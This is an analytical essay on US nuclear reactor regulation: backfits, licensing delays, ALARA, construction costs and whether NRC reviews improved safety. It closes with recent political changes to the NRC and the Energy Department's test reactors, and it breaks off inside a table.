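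Backfits caused the most resentment because the owner had to alter a finished plant. Linda Cohen called them rare and counted only two major ones by 1978. One concerned the emergency cooling system, which floods the reactor core if the normal coolant leaks away. Critics inside and outside the AEC doubted that it would work, and in 1972 the agency opened hearings that lasted 18 months and produced 20,000 pages of testimony. The new standards applied to operating plants too, and Consolidated Edison closed its Indian Point 1 reactor rather than pay for the changes. The other major backfit, which cost only about $1 million per plant, followed a March 1975 fire that damaged hundreds of safety-related cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

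By contrast, the NRC's own history, *No Undue Risk*, reports that by 1976 regulators had required the small Humboldt Bay plant in California, which opened in 1962, to make 64 safety upgrades, 42 of them for features peculiar to its design. Most were presumably too small for Cohen to count as major. Dozens of small orders can still be a heavy burden on one plant, and owners complained that many were expensive and of doubtful benefit.

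Companies and regulators were both to blame for some of the late changes. To save time, the AEC had granted construction permits based on rough designs, and utilities had started building before they finished the details. Staff then found problems in the final designs after the concrete was in place. The 1973 paper on ratcheting identified this as a cause and predicted that standard designs would fix it.

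### What the delays were about

Supporters of nuclear power often blamed licensing delays on opponents who used hearings to stall. Linda Cohen tested this on 116 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974. She recorded the objections that intervenors (outsiders with a formal right to take part) raised in each case, then estimated how much longer cases with each type of objection took than others filed in the same year.

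| Subject of the objection | Estimated extra months | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and emergency systems | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| Quality assurance, evacuation and security | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Form of the environmental review | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Radiation and safety in normal operation | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Technical environmental questions | −2.2 | 2.9 |
| Procedure, such as claims of bias | −3.7 | 2.9 |

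Procedural objections were not associated with longer cases. They should have been if stalling had worked, since nearly all the well-funded intervenors raised them. Intervenors also rarely won, and by Benson's count the hearing boards rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Cohen concluded that delay came mainly from the staff's uncertainty about reactor safety, especially about serious accidents, and that proposals to speed up licensing could therefore make plants less safe.

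Her figures are good evidence against the stalling theory but weaker evidence that the extra time was well spent. Accident objections may have been most common at plants with difficult sites, which would have taken longer anyway. *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, the thesis behind the article, is more critical and describes the problem as the commission's inability to settle how much risk was acceptable. Boards kept hearing arguments about catastrophic accidents and then ruling that the question should be decided elsewhere, so without a risk threshold the same arguments could be raised about every reactor.

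Some delays came from plain inefficiency. The application for the Forked River plant in New Jersey was uncontested but took 37 months, and the agency spent 26 of them assembling a licensing board. For the Hartsville plant in Tennessee, also uncontested, the agency took 33 days to publish a short routine notice and over a year to prepare for and open the hearing.

Licensing was also only part of the lead time for a new plant, which rose from six or seven years to ten or eleven within a decade. Everett Ehrlich of the Congressional Budget Office, in *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (1979), estimated that regulatory reform could not affect about two thirds of the delay. The longest delays came from falling demand for electricity and trouble raising money. But Ehrlich measured delay against each project's target dates, so time a utility had already scheduled for a slow review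 did not count. The estimate therefore probably understates how much time regulation took.

### Three Mile Island

Ehrlich's report came out in March 1979. On 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and partly melted after its operators misread what was happening. The roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray (Andersen 2026, *Nuclear Power's Role in Meeting Energy Demand While Combating Global Warming*).

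The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980 while its staff worked out what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island. It then tightened the licensing of operators, stationed two inspectors at every plant, created an office to study operating data and rewrote its emergency planning rules. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In a 1981 survey, plant operators said that the stream of orders and reports was distracting them from running their plants safely.

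The accident exposed a gap in regulation, though the operators may have been right about the volume of new requirements. Longstreth and colleagues recount that the NRC had until then tried to regulate "power plants not people". Two decades of added requirements had mostly covered hardware, but the accident resulted largely from poor training and a confusing control room. Some of the new requirements were overdue. The NRC added them to the existing hardware rules without asking which of those rules mattered less now that it understood accidents better.

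### Radiation doses and ALARA

The rules on radiation released in normal operation have drawn the most criticism, because they appear to contain a ratchet in their wording. They rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small:

extra cancer deaths = k × total dose

The total dose is measured in person-rem. A rem is a unit of dose, and a person-rem is one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. The NRC has used a k of about 5.8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem. At Three Mile Island, two million people received a thousandth of a rem each, or 2,000 person-rem in total, for which the model predicts about one death. Several hundred thousand of those people will die of cancer from other causes, so no study could detect the extra death. If there is a threshold below which radiation does no harm,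 the true number may be zero. According to *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), the evidence can't settle which model is right below about 10 rem per person.

Under this model every reduction in dose prevents some harm, so a regulator needs a basis for deciding when to stop requiring reductions. ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable", was meant to provide one. The AEC proposed an earlier version, "as low as practicable", for reactor design in 1971, and the NRC adopted the present wording in 1975. By 1978 the NRC generally limited each member of the public's exposure to 0.5 rem a year and told licensees to keep releases as far below that as was reasonable. In regulatory text quoted by Linda Cohen, it told them to weigh "the economics of improvements in relation to benefits to the public health and safety".

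In 1975 the NRC also adopted a value of $1,000 per person-rem of avoided dose for deciding whether a reactor needed more equipment to reduce its releases. It used $2,000 from 1995 and raised this to about $5,200 in 2022, by multiplying the estimated risk of death per person-rem by $9 million, the value it placed on preventing one death. At $5,200 per person-rem, a plant should spend $50,000 on shielding that saves 20 person-rem, worth $104,000, but not on shielding that saves 5 person-rem, worth $26,000, however profitable the plant is.

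### Devanney's argument

Jack Devanney, an engineer and critic of the NRC, argues in *ALARA* that, in practice, regulators call a reduction in radiation exposure achievable if the plant can afford it and still compete with other sources of power. Suppose coal power costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a new reactor could produce power for 4. Regulators can then add requirements that cost 2 cents. If an engineer designs a reactor that could produce power for 3, they can add requirements that cost 3, and the investor who paid for the better design gains nothing. By his account, nuclear power never becomes cheaper than its rivals, and nobody has much reason to improve it.

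Devanney says that nuclear costs rose with the price of coal in the 1970s, but that the requirements added in that decade stayed in place when coal became cheaper after 1980. In *There are only tradeoffs, part 2*, he adds that the NRC has a reason not to push costs any higher, because it needs some applicants to survive. It also charges them about $300 an hour for reviews, which gives it a reason to encourage applications and then review them slowly.

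The wording of the rule contradicts Devanney, because it compares the cost of an improvement with its benefit to health, not with the price of coal. But inspectors and plant managers may not follow the wording. Joslin and colleagues, who defend ALARA, accept that observers have seen it drift towards "as low as possible", and that NRC records don't always show how officials balanced dose against cost. If nobody compares cost with benefit, a manager may well approve whatever the budget allows.

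ALARA can't explain most of what the NRC added in the 1970s, because it covers radiation exposure, while the big backfits concerned cooling and fire. In Linda Cohen's study, challenges over radiation in normal operation, most often about whether releases were low enough, were associated with only half a month of extra licensing time, which is indistinguishable from zero. The NRC's hourly fees came too late to explain the additions, because Congress did not make the agency recover nearly all its budget from the industry until 1990. If the NRC was trying to keep applications coming, it failed, since utilities placed no new orders after 1978.

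Devanney's best-known example has a similar problem. It clearly shows over-caution, but it doesn't support his claim about prices because it happened at a government laboratory in Idaho that was not selling electricity in competition with coal. A forklift there dripped slightly radioactive water along a road. Workers dug a half-mile trench to remove the contaminated surface, then repaved the road with local material that turned out to be more radioactive than what they had removed.

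His argument is more convincing if "reasonable" means reasonable to officials who don't pay for what they require. Such officials will tend to ask for more than the benefits justify, limited mainly by what the applicant can afford. That could apply to any safety requirement without a fixed price, including those on accidents.

The Department of Energy dropped the ALARA principle in January 2026, and the president has ordered the NRC to reconsider it. Joslin and colleagues would keep ALARA and make the calculation compulsory. Officials would first find every option whose benefits exceed its costs, then choose the one with the lowest dose. This could still waste money. Suppose one measure costs $10,000 and saves 10 person-rem, worth $52,000, while another costs $50,000 and saves 11, worth $57,200. Both are worth more than they cost, so officials using this method would choose the second because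 it leaves the lower dose. They would spend an extra $40,000 to save one more person-rem, worth $5,200. To avoid this, they would have to compare the cost of each further step with what that step achieves, as Mendeloff did for acrylonitrile.

### The backfit rule

The most direct attempt to stop requirements from accumulating is section 50.109 of *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the federal regulations on reactor licences. The first version, from 1970, allowed the AEC to order a backfit if it would add substantial protection needed for public safety. It did not require the AEC to weigh that protection against its cost, and it did little to restrain the agency over the next decade.

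The NRC rewrote its backfit rule in 1985. A federal appeals court struck down the new version two years later because it could have let the NRC consider cost when setting the minimum level of safety the law requires. The NRC corrected this and reissued the rule in 1988. Before ordering a backfit, the agency must now show that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the cost to the plant. This calculation also uses the dollar value of a person-rem.

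The NRC can skip the cost test for a change that a plant needs to comply with existing requirements or to provide "adequate protection", the legal minimum. It can also redefine what counts as adequate. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, it used the adequate-protection exception to order American plants to acquire portable emergency equipment. A year later its staff recommended filters on the vents of some older reactors, although the benefits they could quantify were less than the cost. The commissioners declined to order the filters in 2013. The cost test thus seems to restrain the NRC when a change is an optional improvement, but much less when the agency decides it is essential.

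Inspectors could also get round the rule by asking informally, and a manager who agreed took on a new burden that no one had weighed against its cost. A 1994 industry survey by the consulting firm Towers Perrin found that inspectors often wanted more than the regulations required, and 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for not going along with NRC requests. Several utilities paid for the survey, so its findings need some discounting, but Longstreth and colleagues report that the NRC's inspector general confirmed part of them the next year, finding that inspectors did not know how to focus on the issues that mattered most for safety.

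Finally, the rule protects only plants and designs that the NRC has already approved, so a company with a new kind of reactor must satisfy whatever requirements have built up by the time it applies. The rule also applies only to added requirements. An owner who thinks an old requirement is no longer worth its cost must ask the NRC for an exemption or persuade it to start a new rulemaking.

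## Did regulation stop new reactors, and did it make them safer?

American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, and supporters of nuclear power often blame the regulator. Since the AEC and NRC did not turn down applications, the dispute is about how much they slowed construction and raised its cost.

### Costs before and after Three Mile Island

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58% of all reactors ever built. It compares their "overnight" costs, meaning what each would have cost if it had been built in one night, with no interest to pay.

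American reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and opened later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Ted Nordhaus argues in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that American costs rose in two steps, each after a major revision of the rules. The first came after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, when reactors began to take over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more. The second came after Three Mile Island.

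The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the accident. According to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*, costs had already risen by 190% among the 48 reactors started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. Dividing projects by the date of the accident also tends to put troubled projects in the second group, much as dividing reviews by the date of the Calvert Cliffs ruling did with slow reviews, so some of the gap would have appeared without the accident.

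Costs also varied widely within the second group. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* notes that St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years and cost, in 2010 dollars, $3,100 per kilowatt, while the most expensive plants cost nearly $11,000. All these plants had to satisfy the NRC, so its rules can't explain the whole difference.

Costs were already rising before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which counts against blaming the accident alone. It doesn't rule out regulation as a whole, because requirements had been growing since about 1970 and we would expect an early rise in costs if regulation was to blame.

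### Interest and the dispute over overnight costs

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus also concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016), Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that costs had risen from the 1970s onwards in nearly every country in the data. The exception was South Korea, whose figures came from its own nuclear utility and were not independently audited. The French figures left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Including those costs and interest raises the total for the French programme from €73 billion to €106 billion.

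In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues also pointed out that the paper they were criticizing gave inconsistent counts of South Korean reactors, ranging from 24 to 28. They suspected some figures were estimates for unfinished plants. In their own sample of 180 reactors, more than 97% went over budget, and the median overrun was 65%.

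In their reply, *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) said that the critics had confused changes in reactor costs with the gap between each reactor's estimate and its final cost. They were right about this. A reactor can go far over an unrealistic budget and still cost less than the one before it. They also argued that interest rates and financing differ so much between countries and decades that including them would hide any trend in construction costs.

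Overnight costs and total costs are both flawed measures for judging a regulator. A utility pays interest on its construction spending until the plant opens, so a delay adds interest, which overnight costs leave out. Total costs include that interest, but they also depend on interest rates, which no safety regulator controls.

| Construction time | Interest bill at 5% | Interest bill at 10% |
|---|---|---|
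| Six years | $160 million | $350 million |
| Twelve years | $360 million | $870 million |

Doubling the construction time adds $200 million at the lower rate and $520 million at the higher one. If a regulator causes the delay and the central bank raises the rate, $320 million of the added cost comes from the combination, and there is no correct way to divide it between them. This happened on a large scale in the United States, where interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun a decade later, according to *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020).

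### Indirect costs and regulatory costs

Eash-Gates and colleagues also examined which plant costs had risen, using a government database that divides the cost of a standard Westinghouse reactor into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs, which include engineering, supervision, scheduling, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. The rest came from the labour, materials and equipment that went into the plant itself.

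In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke cites the 72% as evidence that changes in regulation during construction drove up costs. But "indirect" is an accounting category that doesn't record why anyone did the work. The hours an engineer spends redrawing a pipe count as indirect whether the NRC has issued a new fire rule or the first drawing put the pipe through a steel beam. And if the NRC requires a thicker wall, the concrete, steel and labour to build it count as direct costs.

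The database's compilers blamed most of the increase on "meeting accountability type requirements", such as regulatory reviews, inspections and testing, in a passage quoted in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). They also listed low worker morale and designs that reached the site too late, but did not estimate how much each cause contributed.

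Eash-Gates and colleagues made such an estimate for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They linked about 30% of the increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with construction, for example when work had to wait for an inspection. They attributed another 30% to research and redesign, and most of the rest to declining performance on site for other reasons. In a survey of six plants, workers attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools.

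The 30% figure could be too low as a measure of regulation's effect, because the redesign category includes changes made partly for safety. It also depends on the researchers' judgment about how to divide the fall in productivity between causes. The containment building's direct costs were only 3–4% of the cost of a plant, so the figure may not apply to the rest of the plant.

Forsyth and colleagues instead compared two model plants from the same database. The plant representing the best-run American projects of 1987 cost $1.46 billion before interest, while the one representing the median project cost $2.53 billion. They attributed 41% of the extra cost, including interest, to the design and management team, 26% to construction subcontractors, 22% to the regulator and 11% to equipment suppliers.

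The regulator's share is partly an assumption. The model attributes all the rework that resulted from starting with an incomplete design to the NRC, although utilities often chose to start early. On the other hand, both model plants had to meet the NRC's requirements, so the comparison misses any cost that those requirements added to every plant. The 22% therefore estimates how much regulation contributed to the gap between good and ordinary projects, not how much cheaper a well-run project would have been under lighter rules.

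### Demand, financing and management

Utilities had other reasons to stop building. They had ordered reactors expecting electricity demand to keep growing quickly. A utility that expects demand to grow by 7% a year must nearly double its capacity in ten years, but if demand grows by 2% a year, it needs only 22% more. Benson lists lower demand forecasts and high interest rates, along with construction costs far over budget, among the reasons utilities abandoned so many unfinished reactors in the 1980s. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

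Utilities also had little reason to control costs. Most were monopolies whose state regulators let them recover their spending from customers, and Nordhaus concedes that this made utilities and reactor manufacturers indifferent to rising costs. Repeating a design did little to lower costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the four standard designs that American utilities built in the largest numbers, and found that for three of them, the first plant built was the cheapest. Changing requirements or poor management could explain this.

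### Licensed reactors that nobody built

Utilities applied for licences again in the late 2000s, under a newer procedure that combines the construction permit and operating licence. These applications provide a test of whether the lack of a licence was what kept utilities from building. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) lists eight projects that received combined licences. The dates below come from *Recommendations to Improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Licensing and Approval Process* (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin, 2023).

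| Project | Reactors | Licence issued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | 2 | February 2012 | Operating |
| Summer 2 and 3, South Carolina | 2 | March 2012 | Abandoned in 2017 after $9 billion of spending |
| Fermi 3, Michigan | 1 | May 2015 | Not built |
| South Texas 3 and 4, Texas | 2 | February 2016 | Not built |
| Levy 1 and 2, Florida | 2 | October 2016 | Not built |
| William States Lee 1 and 2, South Carolina | 2 | December 2016 | Not built |
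| North Anna 3, Virginia | 1 | June 2017 | Not built |
| Turkey Point 6 and 7, Florida | 2 | April 2018 | Not built |

Utilities finished two of the 14 reactors that the NRC licensed. The most obvious reason is cheap gas. New drilling methods cut the average American wholesale price of gas from nearly $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to under $3 in 2012, and a utility can build a gas plant in about two years. The economist Lucas Davis thought the prospects for a nuclear revival had been dim even before the Fukushima accident, and his *Prospects for Nuclear Power* (2011) named construction costs as a key obstacle.

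The NRC might still share the blame for the unbuilt reactors in two ways. The first is delay. The eight licences took an average of 85 months, long enough for a reactor to stop being a good investment. Dominion applied to build North Anna 3 in 2007, when gas was still expensive, and got its licence ten years later. But Dominion caused some of this delay by switching to a different reactor in 2010 and back in 2013.

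The second is the cost of the approved designs. Nordhaus argues that most of the cost of regulation is in the reactors themselves, which have gained safety systems over the decades. The EPR, a French design, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. If American designs are expensive for similar reasons, a utility with a licence could still decide not to build because of the cost of what regulators had required. The unbuilt reactors are good evidence that permission was not enough, but they don't show how much of the construction cost came from safety requirements.

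The two projects that utilities did start had severe problems on site. Vogtle's two reactors cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. Pielke cites a Department of Energy report that blamed unfinished engineering, late deliveries, inexperienced workers and components that failed tests 40–80% of the time. The NRC's requirements probably made some of those tests harder to pass. Delays in regulatory approvals also led to a dispute between Vogtle's owners and contractors over $800 million, which is only about 4% of the project's $21 billion cost overrun.

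The law stopped at least one project. The owner of a proposed third reactor at Calvert Cliffs could not get a licence because the company was French-owned, and the Atomic Energy Act forbids foreign control of American reactors. Congress had imposed that restriction, so the NRC could not waive it.

### France and South Korea

France built many reactors using a design it had adapted from the American company Westinghouse. Its first large series typically took 65 to 90 months per reactor, while American plants in the late 1970s routinely took 150 to 200 months, so the technology itself did not require such long construction times. French costs rose only modestly within each series, but they jumped whenever the state utility moved to a larger and more complex design.

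The reported cost of South Korea's reactors fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, to $1,690 for two begun in 1997. Later reactors cost up to about $2,060 per kilowatt. One state-owned company designs, builds and operates the country's reactors, and it built the same design repeatedly. France also had one state utility, whereas dozens of American utilities bought reactors from four competing manufacturers.

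France and South Korea both regulated their reactors, so regulation doesn't always lead to costs like those in the United States. It may matter more whether the rules change during construction. But the two countries also differed from the United States in ownership, financing and standardisation, and two countries are too few to show which difference mattered most. Weak checks may also have helped keep South Korea's costs low. In 2012 investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and the discovery delayed several plants under construction.

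Costs outside the United States also suggest that the NRC was not the only cause. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found that costs in the seven countries in the 2016 data switched from falling rapidly to rising in the late 1960s and 1970s. The NRC had no authority in the other six countries, but their own regulators may have tightened the rules at about the same time. The shift is therefore stronger evidence against blaming the NRC alone than against blaming regulation in general.

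### What NRC review adds in time and money

The time the NRC's review takes is easier to measure than the cost of meeting its requirements. Bowen and colleagues studied one stage of the review, the report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of up to 15 experts who check the staff's safety evaluation of each new reactor. For the eight combined licences, the panel's report came an average of 2.5 months after the staff's evaluation, or about 3% of the total licensing time. For two recent construction permits for test reactors, this stage took about 11% of the total, mostly because the whole process was much shorter.

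Dividing the committee's budget by the number of reports it issued gives an average of $183,000 to $245,000 per report. This leaves out the time that NRC staff and applicants spent preparing for its meetings, which may have cost as much again. The estimate of 2.5 months is also a minimum, since the committee's smaller working groups had often been meeting for months beforehand. They met 22 times about South Texas. (One of the three researchers, Richard Meserve, is a former chairman of the NRC.)

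The committee does find problems. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, changed its design after the committee told it that the design had unresolved risks, including one in which diluted coolant could restart the nuclear reaction after a shutdown.

The mandatory hearing is harder to defend. By law, the NRC's commissioners or a licensing board must hold a hearing on each new reactor even if nobody objects. Burdick and colleagues, who work at the government's Idaho National Laboratory, examined 13 such hearings and found that each added four to seven months. None changed the staff's findings, though in two cases the commissioners added conditions, mainly because of Fukushima.

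Together, the committee and the hearing took up roughly a tenth of the average 85 months. Most of the rest went on the staff's reviews and on waiting for applicants to supply information or settle their plans. The staff can work much faster when they know the design. They took 18 months to finish their safety evaluation of Hermes, a test reactor, and ten months for its successor, Hermes 2.

The NRC's fees are small compared with the cost of a large plant. Burdick and colleagues cite estimates of about $30 million for a combined licence and $45–90 million for certifying a design that many plants can then use. At the high end, these total $120 million, or 0.3% of what Vogtle cost. But the same fees could make a small project uneconomic, since a $30 million review would add 10% to the cost of a $300 million reactor. Preparing an application costs far more than the fees. NuScale reportedly spent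 over $500 million developing the information for its first design certification, although it would have needed some of that engineering under any regulator.

### Did longer reviews make reactors safer?

Benson tested whether reactors that went through longer reviews had fewer problems in operation. Operators must report certain events to the NRC, such as the failure of a safety system or an unplanned shutdown. Benson counted these reports for 115 reactors from 1984, when the NRC standardised the criteria, to 2020. He compared reactors with one another within the same month and allowed for differences in age, size, builders' experience and state politics.

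Benson estimates that a 1% longer operating licence review was associated with about 0.4% fewer reported incidents. Reviews of applications filed after the Calvert Cliffs ruling took 82 months on average, 3.9 times as long as reviews for licences granted before it. By Benson's estimate, an increase of that size is associated with 42% fewer reported incidents. A reactor that would otherwise report an incident every three months, as was typical after 2001, would report one about every five months.

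Benson doesn't claim that the longer reviews caused the improvement. A utility that was short of money might have slowed construction, which would lengthen the review without any extra scrutiny from the NRC. Careless construction could also have hidden some of the benefit of strictness, because it would tend to cause both a longer review and more incidents later.

Benson's other results give little support to the idea that strictness in general made reactors safer. Later incidents had no detectable relationship with the length of the construction permit review, the amount of state opposition, or the number of times the applicant had to amend its safety reports. If longer reviews did help, they may have helped only when inspectors could examine an almost finished plant instead of a preliminary design.

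Changes after licensing seem to have mattered far more. A typical reactor reported 97% fewer incidents in 2020 than it did in 1984, and newer reactors were no better than older ones. Better training and maintenance are likely reasons, and the NRC's supervision of operating plants may have contributed. Most of the reported incidents were minor, so nobody can convert a 42% reduction into a number of lives saved.

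### Deaths from the fuels that utilities burned instead

Not building a reactor avoids the risk of an accident there, but the power station that replaces it may burn coal or gas. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary paper, estimates that the worldwide slowdown in nuclear construction after the 1986 Chernobyl accident led to the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution, 141 million of them in the United States.

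According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, Makarin and colleagues calculated that the world had 389 fewer nuclear plants than it would have had if the earlier trend in construction had continued. They used satellite measurements of pollution to estimate that each missing plant would have saved more than 800,000 years of life.

Makarin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to Chernobyl and to fossil fuel companies that used the public's fear to influence politicians, so these estimates don't measure the harm done by the NRC. Their explanation is doubtful for the United States, where utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl. Many earlier orders were still nearing completion in 1986, so extending the trend in completed plants probably counts many reactors that nobody was planning to build.

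The number of years lost per plant also looks too high. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that existing reactors had prevented 1.8 million deaths worldwide, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear power may have saved 1.8 million lives*. If preventing each death saved 20 years of life, the total is 36 million years. The world has about 440 reactors, so it is hard to see how 389 more plants could have saved nearly nine times as much, even if some of them had several reactors. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking their figure literally, and did not try to estimate the harm from accidents at the additional plants.

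The lower estimate still implies a large loss. Dividing 1.8 million deaths by 440 reactors gives about 4,000 per reactor. Suppose a new reactor would prevent 4,000 deaths by replacing coal, and that the worst accident would kill 100,000 people. Under the threshold formula, the regulator should permit the reactor unless the chance of that accident over its lifetime exceeds 4,000/104,000, or about 4%. The record of civilian reactors doesn't suggest a risk close to that high.

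Most safety requirements, however, make reactors more expensive rather than block them outright, so utilities build somewhat fewer. If a requirement led utilities to cancel one planned reactor in a hundred, about 40 lives would be lost for each reactor planned. The requirement would be worth that loss if it cut the chance of the worst accident by more than about 0.04 percentage points per reactor. Some requirements might meet that threshold and others might not, so a single figure for the harm done by "regulation" is of little use in deciding which ones to keep.

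The NRC's cost test for backfits leaves out deaths from coal smoke when a utility burns coal instead of building a reactor. Congress gave the NRC the job of protecting the public from radiation, not from air pollution. The agency could therefore set every requirement correctly for its mission and still increase total deaths.

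## Going around a regulator, weakening it and abolishing it

A regulator can carry out its mission correctly and still make powerful enemies, because the mission may leave out things other people want, such as cleaner air or cheap electricity. Those people can try to change the regulator's mind. If that fails, they can look for a way around it, or persuade politicians to weaken or abolish it.

Circumvention means doing the regulated activity in a way the regulator does not control. Farm workers who drive only on private land circumvent the driving test lawfully, and people who drive on the road without a licence circumvent it unlawfully. Either way, the test stays just as strict for everyone who takes it.

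Outsiders weaken a regulator when they reduce its powers, independence or resources, for example by giving it a new mandate, dismissing its leaders or cutting its budget. This affects every decision the regulator makes. If the legislature abolishes the regulator instead, the effect on safety depends on what replaces it.

A legislature can change a regulator's mandate without attacking the regulator. If Congress told a driving authority to give more weight to the safe drivers it turns away, the old pass mark might become too high. Lowering it would reflect the new mission, not decay. Dismissals and budget cuts, however, leave the mission unchanged and make the regulator less able to carry it out.

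### Does obstruction bring this on?

Critics of strict regulators often warn that a regulator that refuses too much will eventually lose its power to refuse anything. If they are right, even people who care only about preventing disasters should want it to approve more.

If the warning is right, politicians will attack slow regulators more often than quick ones. The attacks will come reasonably soon after the obstruction, focus on whatever caused it, and subside once the regulator speeds up. Evidence against the warning would include strict regulators that last for decades, attacks on lax or fast regulators, attacks that begin after a regulator has started to reform, and people bypassing a regulator just as eagerly when its refusals were correct.

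The clearest example in favour of abolition comes from economic regulation. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled airlines, and it granted none of them. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The board was easier to abolish than a safety regulator, because a separate agency regulated safety and Congress could act without much fear of more crashes.

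### The NRC's new mandate

Politicians have weakened the NRC and companies have found a lawful way around it, but nobody has abolished it. The changes began with the ADVANCE Act, a bipartisan law that passed the Senate 88 to 2 and that President Biden signed in July 2024. The act reduced the hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors and relaxed the ban on foreign control that had stopped the third reactor at Calvert Cliffs. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

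In terms of the threshold formula, Congress told the NRC to give B more weight, so some delays that the old mission might have excused became wrongful refusals. The Act looks more like a correction than an attack, because Congress left the legal minimum of "adequate protection" and the commissioners in place.

The NRC had already begun to speed up. It approved the Hermes test reactor in December 2023 and Hermes 2 in November 2024, after much shorter reviews than it had given the large reactors of the previous decade.

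### Executive Order 14300 and the dismissal of Christopher Hanson

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale. It limited decisions on new reactors to 18 months, whereas the eight combined licences had taken an average of 85 months. The order also told the agency to cap its fees, reorganise and cut staff, reconsider ALARA, and set strict conditions for demanding design changes once construction had begun. The last of these measures addresses the mid-construction changes that Bernard Cohen called turbulence and blamed for much of the cost of nuclear plants.

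The order faulted the NRC for failing to approve commercial reactors in recent decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. This criticism is only partly fair. The NRC was slow, but it licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and utilities finished two of them.

Three weeks after signing the order, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners. The deputy director for presidential personnel dismissed him "effective immediately" in a terse note, according to *White House fires NRC commissioner* (Behr, 2025). Hanson said that Trump had acted without cause and "contrary to existing law". No president had fired an NRC commissioner since the agency opened in 1975.

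Trump's effort to take control of independent agencies in general is a more likely explanation for this dismissal than obstruction. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025) presents the dismissal as part of that effort. That spring Trump had also removed members of the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which mostly regulate businesses that need no licence from them and so had little opportunity to obstruct anyone. Obstruction is also a poor explanation because the NRC approved both Hermes projects while Hanson was its chair, from 2021 until January 2025.

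Martucci (2025), in *Trump's NRC firing raises alarms at pro-nuclear and watchdog groups alike*, reports that some supporters of nuclear power, as well as the NRC's usual critics, feared the dismissal would hinder reforms already under way and leave the NRC less efficient and less trusted. Carpenter's argument about drug approvals applies here, because a reactor licence is worth more to investors, neighbours and foreign buyers if they believe that engineers made the decision.

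Trump also brought the NRC's rules under White House review. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said that Trump's orders on nuclear power had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the agency, partly because it now had to submit regulatory changes to the White House for approval. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejected this in an interview for *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026), saying that the NRC followed the administration's general policies, as other executive agencies do, but still made its own regulatory decisions. Both descriptions could be accurate. The White House can shape every rule without intervening in a particular licence, and a commissioner who remembers what happened to Hanson might do what the White House wants without being told to.

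### The Energy Department's test reactors

On the same day as the NRC order, Trump signed another that let developers run test reactors under the Department of Energy's authority instead of an NRC licence. It set the department a goal of getting at least three running by 4 July 2026. The department chose 11 projects in August 2025.

World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) describes a process with many of the same elements as NRC licensing. The company and the department first agree on the design requirements and on how the company will analyse safety. The company then submits a preliminary safety analysis for construction and a final one for operation. Five reactors had started by early August.

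| Reactor | Company | First sustained chain reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Early June 2026 |
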